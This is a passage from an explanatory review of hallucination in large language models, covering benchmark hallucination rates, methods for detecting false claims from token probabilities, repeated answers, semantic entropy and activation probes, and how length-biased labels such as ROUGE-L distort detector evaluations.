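The table shows hallucination rates for three models from 2025. The programming column gives the share of *answers* with at least one invented package, function or similar error, and the other columns give the share of claims that are hallucinated.

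| Model | Web search | Legal cases | Research papers | Medical guidelines | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (thinking) | No | 46.9% | 87.3% | 83.8% | 41.2% |
| GPT-5.2 (thinking) | No | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2 (thinking) | Yes | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% |

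Claude Opus 4.5 with search had the lowest average of the models tested, at 30.2%, and GPT-5.2 with search averaged 38.2%. These averages mix shares of claims with shares of answers. Without programming, the averages are about 31% for Claude and 46% for GPT-5.2, and the gap roughly doubles.

GPT-5 in thinking mode had an error rate of about 1% on LongFact without browsing, but 47% to 87% on HalluHard's three citation tasks. HalluHard's questions are more obscure, and the two tests also define errors differently. A claim is an error on LongFact if it is false, but on HalluHard even a true claim counts as a hallucination if the model cites a source that doesn't contain it. A model working from memory may state a medical fact correctly but cite the wrong guideline for it. The HalluHard rates are therefore a good guide to how far we can trust a model's citations, but they probably overstate how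 many of its claims are false.

Web search helped mostly with invented sources. On research questions, it reduced the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a bad reference from 28.1% to 6.4%. But 51.6% of the model's claims still lacked support in the cited source, compared with 73.8% without search. According to Fan and colleagues, one reason is that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found. The judge could open them, so it could catch details that a model had guessed from a title or summary.

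On the tasks that required citations, hallucination rates rose in later answers. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer appeared again later in the conversation. Another possible reason for the rise is that the follow-up questions asked for more obscure details. In programming, the rate fell over the conversation as the questions became narrower.

Taking at most five claims per answer stops long answers from dominating the results. Fan and colleagues argue that it also reduces the advantage of models that make fewer, less informative claims. This seems only partly right, because a random sample of claims from a cautious answer will still be cautious. The rates still measure precision and don't penalize an answer for leaving out what the user needed.

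### Company figures from late 2026

Newer models have lower reported hallucination rates, but the tests behind those rates can be hard to interpret. OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 listed a hallucination rate of 4.2% on an internal test, compared with 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, found that the company changed these figures to 2% and 9.4% within hours and had restored the original ones by the next day. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version and test run.

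Astra was well ahead of Sol in both sets of figures. But a few percentage points is a lot compared with a rate of 4.2%. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that the model's system card gives almost no details about the test, not even the number of items. If there were 500, the difference between 4.2% and 2% would be only 11 items.

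## Detecting false claims from the model's own signals

Checking claims against outside evidence is slow, and the evidence is sometimes missing. SAFE took almost half an hour per biography in Zhao and colleagues' test. A detector that used only the model's own signals could be much faster and could cover subjects on which a web search finds little.

Researchers have tried to detect false claims from token probabilities, differences between repeated answers to the same prompt, and the model's internal activations, which are the numbers it computes as it generates text.

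### Token probabilities

We get the sequence probability of a whole answer by multiplying the probabilities that the model assigned to its tokens. For a question *x* and an answer with tokens *s*₁ to *s*_N,

*P*(answer) = *P*(*s*₁ | *x*) × *P*(*s*₂ | *x*, *s*₁) × … × *P*(*s*_N | *x*, *s*₁, …, *s*_(N−1))

Each new token lowers the probability of the whole sequence. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a five-token answer has a sequence probability of 0.59, and a 500-token answer has one of about 10⁻²³. The long answer's low probability mostly reflects its length, and the answer could still be entirely true.

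The length-normalised form averages the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of adding them up:

normalised log-probability = (1 / *N*) × Σ log *P*(*s*ᵢ | *x*, *s*₁, …, *s*ᵢ₋₁)

Undoing the logarithm gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.9 for both answers. Perplexity, another common score, is one divided by this mean. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, note that length normalisation has had some success in practice but little theoretical justification.

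An average over a long answer also hides individual errors. Suppose the model assigned a probability of only 0.05 to a year and 0.9 to every other token. The geometric mean falls from 0.9 to 0.50 in a five-token answer, but only to 0.895 in a 500-token answer.

A score for the whole answer can still correlate with its overall accuracy, but this depends on the model. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) compared normalised sequence probability with the factual precision of biographies, and found a correlation of 0.56 for GPT-4o mini and 0.47 for GPT-4o, but only 0.03 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even when the correlation is higher, a single score for a biography does not show which of its claims are false.

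A model's token probabilities can be used to score each claim in an answer separately. Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation*, using answers that Llama 3 8B gave to 200 LongFact prompts. They labelled the claims using Google searches and compared 223 false claims with 223 true ones. They averaged the probabilities of all the tokens in a claim, of only the least probable tokens, and of only the tokens in names and other entities. They also tried the tokens' entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. None of these scores separated true claims from false ones reliably better than chance.

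Qin and colleagues argue that a token's probability reflects the model's confidence in the wording as well as in the facts. For example, a model may give almost all its probability to answers that name Paris as the capital of France, but divide that probability among answers that begin with "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital".

Perplexity did better in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), which scored the names, dates and citations in LongFact answers. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.76 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.71 for Llama 3.3 70B, where chance is 0.5. The labels may partly explain the difference. Qin and colleagues counted a claim as false only if the search results contradicted it, while Obeso and colleagues also counted details that their annotating model could not verify. Obscure details are probably both hard to verify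 and given low probability by the model, which would make perplexity look like a better detector of falsehoods than it is.

Labels can't be the whole explanation, because *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (Liang and Wang, 2025) used the same kind of labels on answers by Qwen2.5 7B and found an AUROC of 0.46 for perplexity and 0.51 for entropy. With results this inconsistent, token probabilities seem too unreliable to use alone on long answers. They work much better on short answers like those in TriviaQA, where Obeso and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.90 for perplexity with the 8B model and 0.81 with the 70B model.

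### Comparing repeated answers

When a model is guessing, it often guesses differently the next time, like the chatbot that gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday. In *SelfCheckGPT* (2023), Manakul, Liusie and Gales turned this into a detector that needs no access to the model's probabilities. In the version that Qin and colleagues tested, it works as follows:

1. The model writes the answer that we want to check.
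2. It writes 20 more answers to the same prompt, choosing its words with some randomness so that the answers can differ.
3. For each claim in the original, a language model decides whether each of the 20 answers supports it.
4. The claim's score is the share of the 20 answers that support it.

If only 4 of the 20 biographies of Sinclair Lewis support the claim that he was born in Chicago, the claim scores 0.2.

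The original study scored whole sentences in 238 GPT-3 passages, mostly about people. The review *Hallucination Detection and Hallucination Mitigation* (2024) lists several other ways to compare the texts, including counting shared word sequences and using a small model trained to recognise when one text implies another. Asking a language model to compare them worked best but needed the most computation. Checking a biography with 50 claims requires 20 more biographies and 1,000 decisions about whether a biography supports a claim.

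The method can also give a claim a low score when the other biographies omit it rather than contradict it. If most of them don't mention where Lewis was born, they don't support any birthplace, including the right one. True but minor details are therefore likely to get low scores.

### Measuring how much the meaning varies

Short answers avoid the problem of silence because every answer addresses the same question. Farquhar and colleagues asked models short-answer questions repeatedly and measured how much the meaning of the answers varied. They wanted to detect confabulations, their term for false answers that change for arbitrary reasons, such as the random numbers used to choose the next word. For example, when asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model may name the right mutation on one attempt and a different one on the next.

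Their measure, semantic entropy, takes three steps:

1. The model answers the question ten times, with some randomness.
2. Another language model groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, so "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" form one group.
3. A program calculates the entropy of the groups:

semantic entropy = −Σ *p*(*c*) × ln *p*(*c*)

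Here *p*(*c*) is the share of answers in group *c*, and the sum runs over all the groups.

Suppose a model says where Sinclair Lewis was born ten times. Seven answers mean Sauk Centre, two mean Minneapolis and one means Chicago. The shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so

semantic entropy = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80

The table compares this with other ways in which the ten answers could divide.

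| Answers in each group | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.69 |
| 7, 2 and 1 | 0.80 |
| Ten groups of 1 | 2.30 |

Grouping answers by meaning matters because ten answers that all mean Sauk Centre could use ten different wordings. Treating each wording as a separate answer would give the maximum entropy of 2.30, even though the answers all agree.

Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers spread, which isn't quite the same as how likely the most common answer is to be right. An even split between two towns has a lower entropy than the 7, 2 and 1 split, even though each town appears in only half the answers. The score also applies to the question as a whole, so it would still be 0.80 if the user happened to see the one answer that said Chicago.

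This version only counts the answers in each group, while the standard version adds up their length-normalised sequence probabilities and rescales the totals to sum to 1. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two versions performed similarly, so the method also works on models whose probabilities aren't available.

In tests with six open models on five sets of questions, including TriviaQA, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79. Ordinary entropy, which ignores meaning, scored 0.69, and a method that shows the model its own sampled answers and asks whether the main one is true scored 0.70.

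Grouping answers by meaning requires judgement, and the model that does it can be too strict. Llama 2 70B was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it sometimes answered 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. The grouping model put these answers in separate groups, so the method flagged a correct answer as a likely confabulation.

### Turning the claims in a biography into questions

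Semantic entropy doesn't apply directly to a biography, which makes many claims at once. Having the model rewrite each sentence doesn't solve this, because one version may describe the person's family and the next their profession, even if the model knows all the facts.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore turned each claim into questions. To check the claim that Lewis was born in Chicago, their program would do the following:

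1. It has a language model write six questions that the claim could answer, such as "Where was Sinclair Lewis born?"
2. It asks the original model each question three times.
3. It groups the three new answers and the original claim by meaning and calculates the entropy.
4. It averages the entropy over the six questions.

If all three new answers to a question are Sauk Centre and the original claim is different, the answers form a group of three and a group of one, and the entropy for that question is 0.56. Without the original claim, the entropy would be zero because the new answers all agree.

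The test covered 150 claims, 45 of them false, from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people. Semantic entropy detected the false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. The test included too few people and false claims to show precisely how much better. Farquhar and colleagues report that most of the method's errors came from poorly targeted questions. The method also takes a lot of computation, because a biography with 50 claims needs 900 new answers.

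### A simpler comparison that works better

The largest recent comparison of these methods favours an approach closer to SelfCheckGPT. Bouchard and colleagues had five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, write biographies and answers about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. They sampled ten more answers to each prompt and compared several ways of scoring each claim. A language model labelled the claims by checking them against Wikipedia.

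The simplest method, claim-response entailment, uses a small model to estimate the probability that each sampled answer implies the claim, and averages these probabilities. Graph-based methods split the sampled answers into claims too. They link each claim to the answers that support it and score the claim by how well connected it is. Question-based methods follow Farquhar and colleagues' approach. The table gives the AUROC range across the five models.

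| Method | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|
| Claim-response entailment | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 |
| Best graph-based method | 0.73–0.80 | 0.66–0.72 |
| Best question-based method | 0.62–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |

Claim-response entailment was the best method or within 0.01 of the best for every model and subject. Graph-based methods did slightly better on biographies, but hardly enough to justify splitting every sampled answer into claims. Sampling ten answers instead of five brought almost no improvement. Asking a model to state its confidence in each claim worked less well than claim-response entailment or graph-based methods, but better than question-based ones.

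Asking questions about the claims failed partly because the claims were so small. Bouchard and colleagues give the example "Katherine Ryan was an actor". The natural question is "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?", but she is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer, so a model that knows this can give a different correct answer each time. "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" avoids the problem but gives the answer away. Farquhar and colleagues used larger claims and asked six questions about each, while Bouchard and colleagues asked only one, so the comparison may understate how well the original method works.

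All these figures may also be somewhat too low, because a true claim that is missing from the Wikipedia article counts as false. Still, an AUROC of 0.7 to 0.8 leaves many errors. When Bouchard and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring half of Gemini 2.5 Flash's biography claims, factual precision rose from 72% to about 90%. Out of 100 claims, that removes about 23 of the 28 false ones, but also about 27 of the 72 true ones, which is over a third of the true information.

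### Training a probe on the model's activations

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called hidden activations, which the model uses to choose its next words. A probe is a small program trained to estimate from these numbers whether the model is writing something false.

To train one, researchers collect answers from the model and label the false parts using outside evidence. They run the model over the answers again and record the activations of one layer at every token. The simplest kind, a linear probe, then calculates

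*p*ᵢ = σ(*w* · *h*ᵢ + *b*)

Here *h*ᵢ is the list of activations at token *i*, and *w* contains one weight for each activation. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results and adds the constant *b*. The function σ turns the total into the probability *p*ᵢ. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until *p*ᵢ is high for tokens in the false parts and low for the others.

A trained probe computes only one weighted sum per token, with no extra answers or search. The *Simple Factuality Probes* paper (2025) reports that its probes need up to 100 times less computation than methods that sample many answers. Labelling the training data takes the most effort.

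### Spotting invented names and dates as the model writes

Obeso and colleagues trained probes to flag false names, dates, citations and similar details while the model is still writing. They chose these details because each one occupies specific tokens, whereas a claim may span a whole sentence and be impossible to judge until the sentence ends.

Claude 4 Sonnet labeled the data by searching the web and marking each detail as supported, not supported or impossible to settle, and the last two both counted as hallucinated. The probes for two Llama models were trained on about 25,000 answers, most of them long.

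Many of the labels are wrong. A person who checked 50 of them agreed with 84%. Obeso and colleagues also planted 904 errors in text based on Wikipedia. Claude found 81% of these errors but wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details.

They compared a linear probe with a LoRA probe, which also adds small sets of trainable weights to the model's earlier layers. These weights can make the signs of an error easier to read but can also change what the model writes. They scored each detail by its highest-scoring token, because in a phrase like "born in 2002", only the last digits may be wrong. The table shows the AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B.

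| Test | Perplexity | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long answers) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench (long answers) | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The probes did far better than semantic entropy on long answers, even on HealthBench, whose health questions were not in the training data. They also did better on TriviaQA, although with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, simple token entropy (0.94) beat the linear probe (0.92).

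The comparison may favour the probes somewhat. Obeso and colleagues cut the text just before each name or date, had the model continue it ten times, and measured the entropy of the continuations, rather than turning claims into questions. A sentence can often continue in several true ways, so the entropy may be high even when the model can state the facts correctly. The researchers also trained and tested the probes on the same kind of labels, so the probes may have learned some of Claude's labelling tendencies, such as marking obscure details as doubtful. The TriviaQA test included only questions that the model answered correctly in all five attempts or in none, which leaves out the borderline cases.

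Even so, a gap of 0.16 to 0.31 on long answers is too large for these problems to explain easily, and the question-based version of semantic entropy did poorly in Bouchard and colleagues' tests. Probes seem to be the strongest of these methods for anyone who can read the model's activations and has labelled answers of the right kind. Bouchard and colleagues didn't test probes, so there is no direct comparison between probes and claim-response entailment.

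An AUROC of 0.90 is still too low for many uses. On LongFact, the LoRA probe caught 72% of false details at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of true ones. If an answer has 100 names and dates and 10 are false, the probe would flag about 7 of the false ones and 9 of the true ones, so more than half of its warnings would be wrong.

Obeso and colleagues also used the probe to stop Llama 3.3 70B from answering SimpleQA questions when any token's score was too high. Without the probe, the model attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Stricter thresholds improved its accuracy on the questions it still attempted, but thresholds strict enough to reduce hallucinations meaningfully also blocked about half of its correct answers.

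Some false claims contain no false name or date. In "Elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946", the organisation is real, but the person may never have been a member. The annotating model sometimes marked the whole phrase in such cases. The probes also had an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.88 on mathematical problems, which suggests that they learned more than how to recognise invented names.

### Do probes work on new kinds of text?

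A probe can learn signs of error that hold only for its training data. In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues trained probes on three tasks in which the model has to stick to a given text. The probes were reliable on the kind of data they were trained on but did poorly on other tasks. Probes trained on errors people planted in the text were also poor at finding errors that models made themselves.

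Farquhar and colleagues similarly found that a simple probe trained on the model's activations became less accurate when they tested it on a different set of questions. Semantic entropy avoids this problem because it needs no training.

Qin and colleagues compared probes with other methods on LongFact answers and biographies written by Llama 3 8B. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of true claims accepted and the share of false claims rejected, so chance is 50%. The last column shows the results of training on LongFact and testing on biographies.

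| Method | LongFact | Biographies | Biographies, after training on LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the model how likely the claim is to be true | 53.4% | 56.3% | No training |
| SelfCheckGPT, with 20 more answers | 69.1% | 71.9% | No training |
| Ask the model whether the claim is true or false | 69.9% | 72.3% | No training |
| Probe | 74.4% | 77.0% | 71.1% |
| Fine-tune the model to judge claims | 76.1% | 78.2% | 74.7% |

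When the test changed, the probe lost its advantage and became slightly less accurate than asking the model "true or false?", which requires no training and only one short reply per claim. Fine-tuning, which adjusts the model itself to make it better at judging claims, kept a small lead.

Obeso and colleagues' probes carried over to medical answers much better. One likely reason is that their training prompts were varied, covering law, medicine, science, history, biographies and research citations. Answer length also mattered. On TriviaQA's short answers, probes trained only on long answers scored less than 0.05 AUROC below probes trained on TriviaQA itself. On long answers, probes trained only on short ones scored about 0.10 below probes trained on long ones, however many training examples were used.

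A probe trained on one model could also check text by another, usually scoring only 0.02 to 0.04 lower. This lets researchers check a closed model's answers by running them through an open one. It also suggests that the probes don't depend only on the uncertainty of the model that wrote the text. They may partly use the reading model's knowledge to detect claims that look wrong. Probes on small models were worse at checking text by larger ones, perhaps because the small models lacked the knowledge to recognise unfamiliar facts as true.

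More complicated probes may do better, but the evidence is unclear. Liang and Wang replaced the linear probe with a small neural network and reported that the AUROC on LongFact rose from 0.90 to 0.95. However, their results table gives the same figures for AUROC and accuracy to four decimal places. The two measures would rarely match, so one set of figures is probably a mistake. At a false alarm rate of 10%, the neural network caught 70% of hallucinated details, only slightly more than the linear probe's 69%.

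### Finding the error within one answer

A detector can have a good AUROC overall and still be no help in finding the error in a particular answer. Suppose a model solves an easy problem with high confidence and fails at a hard one with low confidence. When items from both answers are pooled, confidence appears to predict correctness very well. But within the hard answer, the few correct items may have no higher confidence than the wrong ones.

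Amit and colleagues calculated a confidence score for each item in a model's answer from the item's token probabilities, using their matrix, DNA and other exactly checkable tasks. Within a single answer, many models had an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.7, so their confidence was often little better than chance at identifying the wrong items. When the researchers compared items from different answers, confidence predicted whether a whole line, such as a matrix row, was correct much better than it predicted whether a single number was.

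This seems to conflict with Bouchard and colleagues' finding that detection works better on claims than on sentences, but the two studies tested different kinds of output. A sentence in a biography often mixes well-known facts with guesses, so a single score doesn't describe it well. The numbers in a row of a matrix come from the same calculation and are more likely to be wrong together. Bouchard and colleagues also used a different signal, which came from comparing sampled answers. Scoring each claim makes sense for a biography, but the lowest score doesn't reliably identify the false claim.

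Amit and colleagues also found that reasoning made confidence less useful for detecting false claims. They compared pairs of models with the same architecture and size, one trained to reason and one not. On average, reasoning raised precision by 78% in relative terms but lowered the AUROC by 23%. Asking an ordinary model to reason step by step had the same effects, but smaller.

They did not establish why this happens. A reasoning model may reach its answer before it writes the final version, then copy it with high confidence whether it is right or wrong. The confidence scores left out the reasoning, so they would miss any uncertainty there. Another possibility is that reasoning corrects the obvious errors, so those that remain are harder to detect. In either case, a threshold that works for an ordinary model may fail for a reasoning model, and many current systems reason by default.

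Asking the models to state their confidence didn't help. Scores based on token probabilities were significantly better at ranking the items and at matching how often they were right. The best score for ranking was the sum of the token log-probabilities, which is the log of the sequence probability, not normalised for length. Sequence probability can therefore be useful when the answer is a single number, even though it is almost uninformative about a 500-word answer.

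### Falsehoods that a model repeats consistently

If most of the training texts that mention a person give the same wrong year of birth, a model can learn to assign that year as high a probability as it would a correct one, and it will then repeat the year every time. Ten sampled answers will form one group with a semantic entropy of zero, and all 20 of SelfCheckGPT's extra biographies will support the error. In a University of Oxford (2024) announcement, Farquhar said of semantic entropy, "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

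Probes have a slightly better chance of catching the error because they learn from labels based on outside evidence. A probe might learn, for example, that details about minor historical figures are often wrong, and so flag the year. But it would also flag true details about similar people. If the activations for the false year look just like those for a true one, no probe can tell them apart.

It is hard to say how many errors are of this kind. Farquhar and colleagues argue that arbitrary errors were a large share of all errors in the models they tested, because semantic entropy predicted wrong answers better than a trained probe that could also detect other kinds of error. Those models date from 2023 and had no access to search. A model that looks up its answers can repeat an error from a faulty web page, and ten answers based on the same page will agree.

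## How answer length distorts tests of hallucination detectors

To calculate a detector's AUROC, researchers need to know which answers are false. With thousands of answers to label, they usually use a program. If the program tends to label long answers false even when they are right, a detector that treats long answers as risky can get a high AUROC without being good at finding false answers.

### How two errors can look like success

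Many tests of detectors label answers with ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap designed for grading summaries. It resembles token F1 but counts only shared words that appear in the same order in both texts:

ROUGE-L F1 = 2 × shared words in order / (words in the answer + words in the gold answer)

Researchers choose a threshold, such as 0.3 or 0.5, and label every answer that scores below it as a hallucination. The threshold limits how long a correct answer can be and still pass. If the gold answer is one word and an answer of *n* words contains it, the score is 2/(*n* + 1). At a threshold of 0.3, the answer can have at most five words to pass. A two-word gold answer raises the limit to 11 words.

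Some detectors, such as sequence probability, also penalize length. When such a detector gives a long correct answer a high risk score and ROUGE-L labels the same answer as false, the test counts the detector's mistake as a correct detection.

The table shows six invented replies to quiz questions. Detector A only counts words. Detector B's risk scores are also invented, and they do not depend on length.

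| Reply | Correct? | ROUGE-L F1 | Label at 0.3 | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Yes | 1 | Right | 1 | 0.3 |
| It was Bram Stoker | Yes | 0.67 | Right | 4 | 0.2 |
| Jane Austen published Pride and Prejudice in 1813 | Yes | 0.22 | Wrong | 8 | 0.1 |
| The Spanish artist Pablo Picasso painted Guernica in 1937 after the bombing of the town | Yes | 0.24 | Wrong | 15 | 0.7 |
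| Sally Ride (asked for the first woman in space) | No | 0 | Wrong | 2 | 0.8 |
| Saturn has the shortest day of any planet in the solar system | No | 0 | Wrong | 12 | 0.6 |

Pairing each false reply with each correct one gives eight pairs. Detector A ranks the false reply as riskier in four of them, so its true AUROC is 0.5, the same as chance. Detector B does so in seven, for an AUROC of 0.88. The ROUGE-L labels mark four replies "wrong" and two "right", which again makes eight pairs. Detector A, the word counter, now ranks the "wrong" reply as riskier in seven pairs, for an AUROC of 0.88, while detector B, the better detector, does so in only six, for 0.75.

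### Random errors and shared errors

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, showed mathematically why this kind of labelling error is worse than random error. Suppose that, among answers that are equally right or wrong, the labeller's mistakes have nothing to do with the detector's scores. Let *a* be the share of answers labelled right that really are right, and *b* the share labelled wrong that really are wrong. Their result then simplifies to

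measured AUROC = 0.5 + (*a* + *b* − 1) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

If *a* and *b* are both 0.9, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 scores 0.74, and one with a true AUROC of 0.70 scores 0.66. Every detector's AUROC moves the same proportion of the way towards 0.5, so the better detector still scores higher, provided the test is large enough and *a* + *b* is above 1.

The formula fails when the labeller's mistakes depend on something that also affects the detector's scores. In the invented example, *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.5. If the mistakes had been random, we would expect measured AUROCs of about 0.5 for detector A and 0.69 for detector B. But both mistakes fell on long answers, which raised detector A's measured AUROC to 0.88. A larger test would not correct this, because the labeller would make the same kind of mistake on the new answers.

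Length is only one possible cause of this distortion. Santilli and colleagues suggest that rare words could have a similar effect. A detector may give unfamiliar wording a higher risk score, and an overlap score may count it as wrong because it differs from the gold answer.

### Eight detectors and seven kinds of labels

Santilli and colleagues then tested whether the problem occurs in practice. They applied eight detection methods to answers from four small models (Qwen2.5 7B, Falcon 7B and two versions of Mistral 7B) on four sets of questions, including TriviaQA and SimpleQA. They kept the answers and detectors the same and changed only the scoring function used to label the answers. Of the seven functions they tried, some measured word overlap, some compared numerical representations of meaning, and others were judge models.

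Changing the labels changed the ranking of the detectors. Sequence probability, perplexity and probes moved the most. Two baselines used only the length of the answer, in tokens or characters. They were competitive with real detectors when the labels came from word overlap or numerical representations, but came last when the labels came from judge models.

To find out which labels to trust, four annotators compared each of 450 answers from Qwen2.5 7B with the gold answer. The two judge models, Qwen2.5 72B and AlignScore (a smaller model trained to check whether two texts are consistent), agreed with the annotators best. ROUGE-L F1 agreed much less well, and its best threshold varied with the questions and with how wordy the answers were.

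ROUGE-L recall ranked third. It measures the share of the gold answer's words that appear in the model's answer in the same order, and Santilli and colleagues required all of them to appear. Like containment match, it does not penalize long answers but can accept a wrong answer that mentions the right one.

Probes face an additional risk because they learn from labels. If the labels wrongly mark long answers as incorrect, the probe can learn to recognise long answers, and it will score better for doing so on a test with the same kind of labels.

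### From 0.85 to 0.58

Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, measured how much detectors' scores change when a judge model (GPT-4o mini) replaces ROUGE-L. They used Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SQuAD without its accompanying passages. A ROUGE-L score below 0.3 counted as a hallucination.

The table shows AUROCs on Natural Questions, with no sample answers in the prompt. Eigenscore measures how much the model's internal activations vary across ten answers to the same question.

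| Detector | Mistral, ROUGE-L labels | Mistral, judge labels | Llama, ROUGE-L labels | Llama, judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Eigenscore | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Perplexity | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.74 |

With ROUGE-L labels, length alone beat every detector in the study on these questions for both models, which strongly suggests that the labels largely measured length. ROUGE-L accepted only 7.8% of Mistral's answers, while the judge accepted 39.0%, so ROUGE-L must have rejected at least four-fifths of the answers the judge accepted.

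Perplexity's score for Mistral fell from 0.852 to 0.584, the largest drop of any established detector. Janiak and colleagues report a 45.9% loss, but they divide the difference by the lower score. Dividing by the original score gives 31%. Both percentages understate the loss, because random guessing would score 0.5.

That result is also odd because perplexity fell as Mistral's answers got longer (a correlation of −0.42), so labels that penalize length should have lowered its AUROC. None of the AUROCs in the paper is below 0.5, so Janiak and colleagues may have reversed any detector that ranked the answers backwards. If so, the 0.852 comes from treating low perplexity as the warning sign. Length would still explain the high score, but the score would be little evidence of how well perplexity works as people normally use it.

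The losses were also less general than the steep drops across all methods that the paper's conclusion mentions. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy's score for Llama rose from 0.77 to 0.83 when the judge replaced ROUGE-L, and perplexity's from 0.73 to 0.79. Averaged over the three sets of questions, semantic entropy's score changed by only 0.01 for Llama and fell by 0.07 for Mistral, so most of its apparent success was real.

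Adding five sample questions with very short answers to the prompt brought ROUGE-L's results closer to the judge's. On Natural Questions, the share of Mistral's answers that ROUGE-L marked correct rose from 7.8% to 20.9%, while the share the judge marked correct fell slightly, to 35.8%. The examples made the answers shorter but not more accurate, and the gap between the two AUROCs for perplexity shrank from 0.27 to 0.17.

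Janiak and colleagues also repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers, which added length but no information. On Natural Questions, four repetitions raised the AUROC with ROUGE-L labels from 0.85 to 0.96. Repetition would not have raised the score of a detector that measured accuracy.

### How far to trust the judge

To compare the two kinds of labels with human judgement, three people checked 200 of Mistral's answers to Natural Questions. ROUGE-L and the judge each caught 95.7% of the hallucinations, but 60% of the answers that ROUGE-L flagged were correct, compared with 26% of those the judge flagged.

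These rates don't apply to ordinary answers, because Janiak and colleagues deliberately chose answers on which ROUGE-L and the judge disagreed. The sample must also include some answers that both methods flagged, although an appendix describes it as consisting entirely of disagreements. If the methods had disagreed on every answer, they could not both have caught nearly all the hallucinations. The sample still contains a much higher share of difficult cases than usual, which probably makes both methods look less accurate than they are.

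The text also describes ROUGE-L inconsistently, first as having low precision, then as having high precision and missing many errors. The figures support only the first description. ROUGE-L missed few hallucinations but raised many false alarms, as we would expect if it rejects correct answers for being long.

### Is length a good detector or a bad one?

The two studies seem to disagree about how well length detects hallucinations when a judge model supplies the labels. Santilli and colleagues found that length ranked last, while Janiak and colleagues found that it could rival much more complex detectors, including semantic entropy. The table shows their AUROCs with judge labels and five sample answers in the prompt, averaged over the three sets of questions.

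| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Average length of ten answers | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Variation in length across ten answers | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Length of one answer | 0.67 | 0.69 |

Some of this disagreement comes from different definitions of a length baseline. The length baselines that score closest to semantic entropy use ten answers per question, as it does. Answers that vary in length probably vary in content too, so this variation is partly a crude measure of consistency. The length of a single answer is closer to what Santilli and colleagues tested. For Llama, it scored lower than all five established and new detectors in the same comparison, but for Mistral, it beat perplexity and one other detector. Papers can therefore describe similar AUROCs as "last" or "competitive", depending on which other detectors they test.

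The prompts probably explain much of the remaining difference. Santilli and colleagues asked for "a single brief but complete sentence". A model that follows this instruction might write "The capital of Australia is Canberra" or "The capital of Australia is Sydney", which have the same number of words. Janiak and colleagues asked for answers "as briefly as possible". A model that knows the answer can write "Canberra", while one that is unsure may add background or qualifications.

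Janiak and colleagues' own test of four prompts supports this explanation. The accuracy of the first prompt matches their figure for Mistral on TriviaQA.

| Instruction | Average length of wrong answers, relative to correct ones | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer as briefly as possible | 2.2 | 69.7% |
| Answer in few words | 2.1 | 69.8% |
| Answer the question | 1.4 | 63.4% |
| Give a detailed and comprehensive answer | 1.0 | 60.4% |

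When the prompt asked for brevity, wrong answers were about twice as long as correct ones. When it asked for detail, the difference disappeared, so length no longer helped identify wrong answers. The last row needs some caution because half of the detailed answers were within about 8% of the average length, so a limit on output may have cut many of them off. That could have hidden a difference in length, and also lowered accuracy if some answers ended before they addressed the question. But the difference had already narrowed when the prompt said nothing about length.

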